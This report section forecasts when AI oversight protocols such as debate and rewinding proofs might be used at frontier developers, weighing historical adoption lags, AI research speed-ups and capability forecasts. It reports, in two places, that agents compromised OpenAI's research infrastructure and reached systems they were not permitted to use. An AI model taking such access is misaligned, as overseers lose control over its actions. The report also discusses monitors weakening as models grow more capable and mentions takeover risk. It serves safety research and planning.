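| Feasible in principle | 2023 | 2023, on the same condition |
| Prototype with measurements | By 2024 | Not reached |
| First product | None known, or 2025 if DeepSeek's method counts | None known |
| Routine use | Not reached | Not reached |

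For tasks with checkable answers, this report dates the prototype to the first experiments that trained debaters and measured the judge's accuracy. Evidence that training also improves a model's own answers on unsaturated problems came in 2026. The theorems require the argument to be broken into smaller claims for the judge to check, but in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment the critic, Bob, wrote only one short critique of the whole solution.

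DeepSeekMath-V2 does not count as the first product under the standard used in the earlier comparison of proof systems, which included only products that used an idea in roughly its original form. It fails that standard because DeepSeek's method has no debaters competing to win over a judge. If it did count, the first product would have come seven years after the first theorem.

The experiments with human judges come closest to a prototype for tasks without checkable answers, but they used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, and nobody trained a model on the human verdicts. A prototype would have to use debate to train a model on work such as research planning. Experts not involved in the training could then compare its plans with those of a model trained without debate.

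## Estimating when oversight protocols could matter for frontier AI

Debate or one of its successors would reach the first-product milestone when a developer of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) relied on it to train or supervise a model that the public uses. No developer has announced doing so. Estimates of when it might happen vary by decades, depending on the starting event and the historical lag added to it.

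### Dates from historical lags

| Starting event | Historical lag | Years | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate theorem, 2018 | Fiat and Shamir's protocol to encrypted films on Sky | 4 | 2022 |
| Debate theorem, 2018 | First model checking papers to Intel's formal verification group | 14 | 2032 |
| Debate theorem, 2018 | Average for Redwine and Riddle's software technologies | 17 | 2035 |
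| Debate theorem, 2018 | Kilian's short argument to Zcash | 24 | 2042 |
| First experiments that trained debaters, 2024 | Pinocchio to Zcash | 3 | 2027 |
| Rewinding prototype, 2026 | Pinocchio to Zcash | 3 | 2029 |

No debate product had appeared by 2022, so debate has not reached deployment as quickly as the television smart card did. Fiat and Shamir's prover only had to do a few multiplications with a secret it already held, while a debater has to find the flaw in an argument.

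The 2032 date assumes that debate resembles model checking, which researchers could immediately run on small designs and which Intel took up seriously after an expensive failure. The date also depends on what counts as adoption, because Intel's group began as a research team. Production use followed in 1999, 18 years after model checking was introduced, and the same lag would put debate at 2036. If a research team is enough, debate reached this point by 2026, when Google DeepMind published its training experiment.

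The 2042 date assumes that the prover's computation is the main obstacle, since theorists spent most of the years before Zcash reducing it. Debate went from all-powerful debaters to realistic ones in only five years, so 24 years may be too long. It could also be too short, because debates about human judgment lack the exact definition of a correct answer that Kilian's successors always had.

The 2029 estimate assumes that the rewinding prototype is as close to a product as Pinocchio was in 2013. Pinocchio could already produce proofs about a range of ordinary programs, and Zcash needed proofs about only one. The rewinding prototype has checked majority votes about handwritten digits, with every oracle answer stored in advance. It may be more like the 2011 prototype for multiplying matrices, which came five years before Zcash. The same gap would move the estimate to 2031. Pinocchio was also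 the only prototype in its benchmark group that led to a product so quickly.

### When AI does part of the research

People did nearly all the research behind those lags, but AI now does some research. In a simple model that accounts for this, the wait is A/s + B years, where A is the number of years people would need for the remaining work that AI can speed up, s is the factor by which AI speeds it up, and B is the number of years needed for the remaining work that AI does not speed up.

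Suppose the remaining work would take eight years without AI, including six years of work that AI can speed up (A = 6) and two that it can't (B = 2). If AI makes the first part four times faster (s = 4), the wait is 6/4 + 2 = 3.5 years, or until mid-2030 if we count from December 2026. The wait can't fall below two years, however large s becomes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the speedup from adding processors.

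The table gives the wait in years for three ways of dividing the same eight years of work.

| Speed-up (s) | A = 6, B = 2 | A = 4, B = 4 | A = 2, B = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.7 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 6 |

When s is 4, each year of work that belongs in B instead of A adds nine months to the wait. Raising s from 4 to 10 saves about eleven months in the first column but less than four in the last.

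The best public evidence about the current value of s is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories.

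METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Since 80% of a 90% gain is 72%, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. At that speed, the eight years of work in the example would take about 5.5 years and finish in mid-2032.

METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure also describes model improvement rather than oversight research. Oversight research could have a higher s if it is mostly proofs and code, or a lower one if it is mostly studies with human judges.

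The speed-up may also increase during the wait. If s starts at 1.7 and doubles each year, AI-assisted researchers complete 1.7 years' worth of A in the first year and 3.4 in the second. The remaining 0.9 takes another seven weeks, and adding B gives a total of about 4.1 years.

The formula also assumes that B starts only after A ends. If the two ran at the same time, the wait would be the longer of A/s and B, which is two years when s is 4. Developers could start some of B now, such as collecting human judgments, but they cannot test a finished protocol before it exists.

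### What AI speeds up

Mathematical proof clearly belongs in A. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The collection contained 722 manuscripts (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These 17 are about 2% of the total, though OpenAI made further corrections later that month.

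Formalization, which turns a written proof into one that a computer can check, has also become much faster. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the 15,000-page proof that Babai and colleagues used as an example in 1991. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Formalization could also help oversight theory. The first version of prover-estimator debate had a false main theorem, whose proof a checker would have rejected.

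AI also helped to produce the rewinding prototype. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* discloses that AI tools wrote large portions of the code, drafted parts of the text and looked for mistakes. The researchers developed the theoretical model and the construction themselves. Their prototype appeared about four months after the paper by Chen and colleagues on which it builds, and two people worked on both. Going from Ishai and colleagues' theory to the 2011 prototype took four years, although researchers then had fewer components to reuse.

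Research that depends on judgment is harder to hand over, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised its agents' research judgment. Even so, OpenAI estimated that the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. When discussing ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the interviewees credited people, but they said that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some work that belonged in B earlier in the year may therefore have moved to A.

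According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study in which this had already happened in software development. Coding agents produced more code, but the need for human review absorbed the gains. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests.

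By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic. However, much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, while oversight protocols would be most useful for tasks without them.

### What remains in B

Collecting human judgments may take less time than it seems, at least for a trial. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company has broken. Suppose each check requires 80 expert answers, as in the prototype's largest test, and each answer takes one minute. A trial with 1,000 checks would need about 1,333 hours, which twenty experts could finish in under two weeks. A training run with 100,000 checks would need about 133,000 hours,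 or about 67 years of full-time work for one person. The developer could train another model to predict the experts' answers, but would still need new human answers to find that model's errors.

Agreeing on what the experts should judge may take longer. AI can draft a definition of a violation and look for contradictions in it, but people have to choose between reasonable interpretations. Someone also has to decide how many wrong decisions are acceptable, and in what circumstances.

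Building a protocol into a developer's training system could be quick if the need were urgent. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It restored the service with additional restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The restrictions limited access but did not change how the models earned rewards. A new reward system would also need training runs to show that it did not make the models worse.

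Trust in an oversight protocol has to come partly from searching for flaws, which AI can greatly shorten, and partly from a record of real use, which takes time to build up. One of the Zcash flaws went unnoticed for four years until an engineer using a new AI model found it in a day. But if the model searching for flaws has the same blind spots as the model under supervision, finding nothing is weak evidence that the protocol is sound.

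The two years for B could therefore consist of six months to agree on a specification, six months to build the protocol into training and a year of trial use, though these durations are guesses. A narrow task with clear rules might take less than a year, while people may never agree on a specification for some broad tasks.

### Forecasts of AI that can do AI research

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. They expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

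OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

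| Date | Oversight protocols | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | | Superhuman AI researcher likely (Lifland and colleagues) |
| March 2028 | | Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) |
| End of 2028 | Earliest possible date if B = 2 | |
| 2029 | Three years after the rewinding prototype | |
| 2030 | A = 6, B = 2 and s = 4 | AI matches the best experts in every field (Patel) |
| 2032 | A = 6, B = 2 and s = 1.7 | |
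| 2040 | | Full automation (Erdil's median) |
| 2042 | 24 years after the debate theorem | |

If Erdil's median is right, most of the historical lags are short enough for debate to reach a product first. If OpenAI meets its target, none of the calculated dates after 2027 would be early enough. For a protocol to be in use by March 2028, all the remaining work would have to be done in about 15 months. Even if B took only six months, AI would have to complete six years' worth of A in nine months, so s would have to be 8.

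Forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their earlier scenario had predicted, later revised to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts then underestimated the pace of progress. Less than three months before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

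The early forecasts also share evidence. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest single influence on their update, and Patel cites it near the start of his essay. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between two independent estimates, and an error in METR's figure would affect both forecasts.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper that introduced debate, takes the early dates seriously. He thinks there is a one-in-three chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government, unless developers slow down. This is Patel's summary of his view, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

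The dates in the two columns also depend on each other. A large s may require the AI researchers that need oversight, and then the protocol could not be ready before they arrive. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would be dangerous. Mathematical proofs are less risky to delegate because a proof checker can verify them regardless of who wrote them, but there is no such checker for experiments on human judges. Even with proofs, people still have to confirm that the theorem states what they need.

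### Reasons for a shorter or longer wait

Only a few companies train frontier models, so routine use of a protocol would require persuading far fewer organisations than model checking did. This does not help with the first product, which needs only one adopter in either case. But such a small market gives outside companies little reason to build and maintain tools, and formal methods experts ranked poor tools among the main obstacles to adoption.

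A developer also controls the computer that runs its model, so it can rewind the model, which a blockchain user cannot do to a stranger's machine. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* uses this to work with 40 bits of security instead of the 128 bits targeted by an existing SNARK, and its prover does not have to compute the whole encoded proof. But the break-in at OpenAI in July showed that agents can get into systems they are not supposed to use, so a developer would first have to make sure that the model could not store information where rewinding would not erase it.

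The need for oversight is strong too. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume that safety research will keep pace with capabilities. But when the company faced an urgent problem, it tightened access and increased monitoring, which it could do immediately.

Competition from such methods could make the wait much longer. Cloud customers chose hardware attestation over proofs because it was cheap and good enough, and AI developers may choose monitoring for the same reasons. However, computing time may be less of a problem than the rewinding experiment suggests. Its prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run, but if each oracle answer required running a large model, both the prover and the direct run would spend most of their time on those answers, and the ratio would fall.

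OpenAI warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, so monitoring may also become less reliable. The soundness of a rewinding proof does not depend on how capable the prover is. This gives developers a reason to adopt such proofs later, even if monitoring is enough now.

Developers might also avoid a protocol that slowed their work. In August 2026 OpenAI required its Astra models to run in more secure research environments. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, and increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. If a protocol covered only the most capable models, researchers might similarly move their experiments to models it didn't cover.

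Frequent model releases create another difficulty, because experimental results from one debater and judge may not apply to the next pair. The theorems are less affected, since they cover any prover that meets their assumptions. AI agents could also repeat many of the experiments for each new model. Studies with human judges would still take time, especially if more persuasive models led people to make different mistakes.

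Faster research would help less with the lack of a specification. Nobody can state exactly what makes a research plan good, and a protocol can only enforce the standard that its judge applies. A narrow first use would avoid much of this problem, as device drivers did for model checking. For example, a developer could check whether the sources cited in a long report support its claims. Each check would have a fairly clear answer, and the developer could choose tasks in which one mistaken judgment would not change the result. But success there would not show that the protocol worked for research plans.

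### Influence without a deployed protocol

A theorem can affect frontier AI even if no developer uses its protocol. The original PCP constructions never reached a product, but later researchers used techniques from them to build SNARKs. Developers could similarly borrow from debate the idea of rewarding critics for finding flaws during training, with or without a guarantee of soundness.

This kind of influence is difficult to establish. DeepSeek's training method resembles debate, but its designers justify it with practical observations, so they might have built it without the theory. Self-proving models have a clearer connection to the theory. In a 2024 paper described by Chen and colleagues, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and two other researchers proposed training a model to give an answer together with an interactive proof that the answer is correct. Their proposal applies interactive proofs,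 which Goldwasser helped introduce in 1985, directly to training. It covers only computations that already have such proofs, which excludes most questions of human judgment.

Theory can also shape a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the 2025 safety case sketch based on debate, the theorem helps identify what a developer would have to measure, such as whether training has come close to the best strategies. A developer could use those measurements to find gaps in its evidence even if it trained the model another way. If a published sketch counts as influence, it came seven years after the first debate theorem. A stricter milestone would be a released model whose safety case uses a debate theorem to support one of its steps.

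Impossibility results can be useful as soon as someone proves them. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan ruled out a general single-prover method in 2025, so a developer who wants to check one model's work without a second model knows to look for tasks that can tolerate a few wrong answers. The developer can also redesign a task, for instance by basing a decision on many separate judgments so that no single one determines it.
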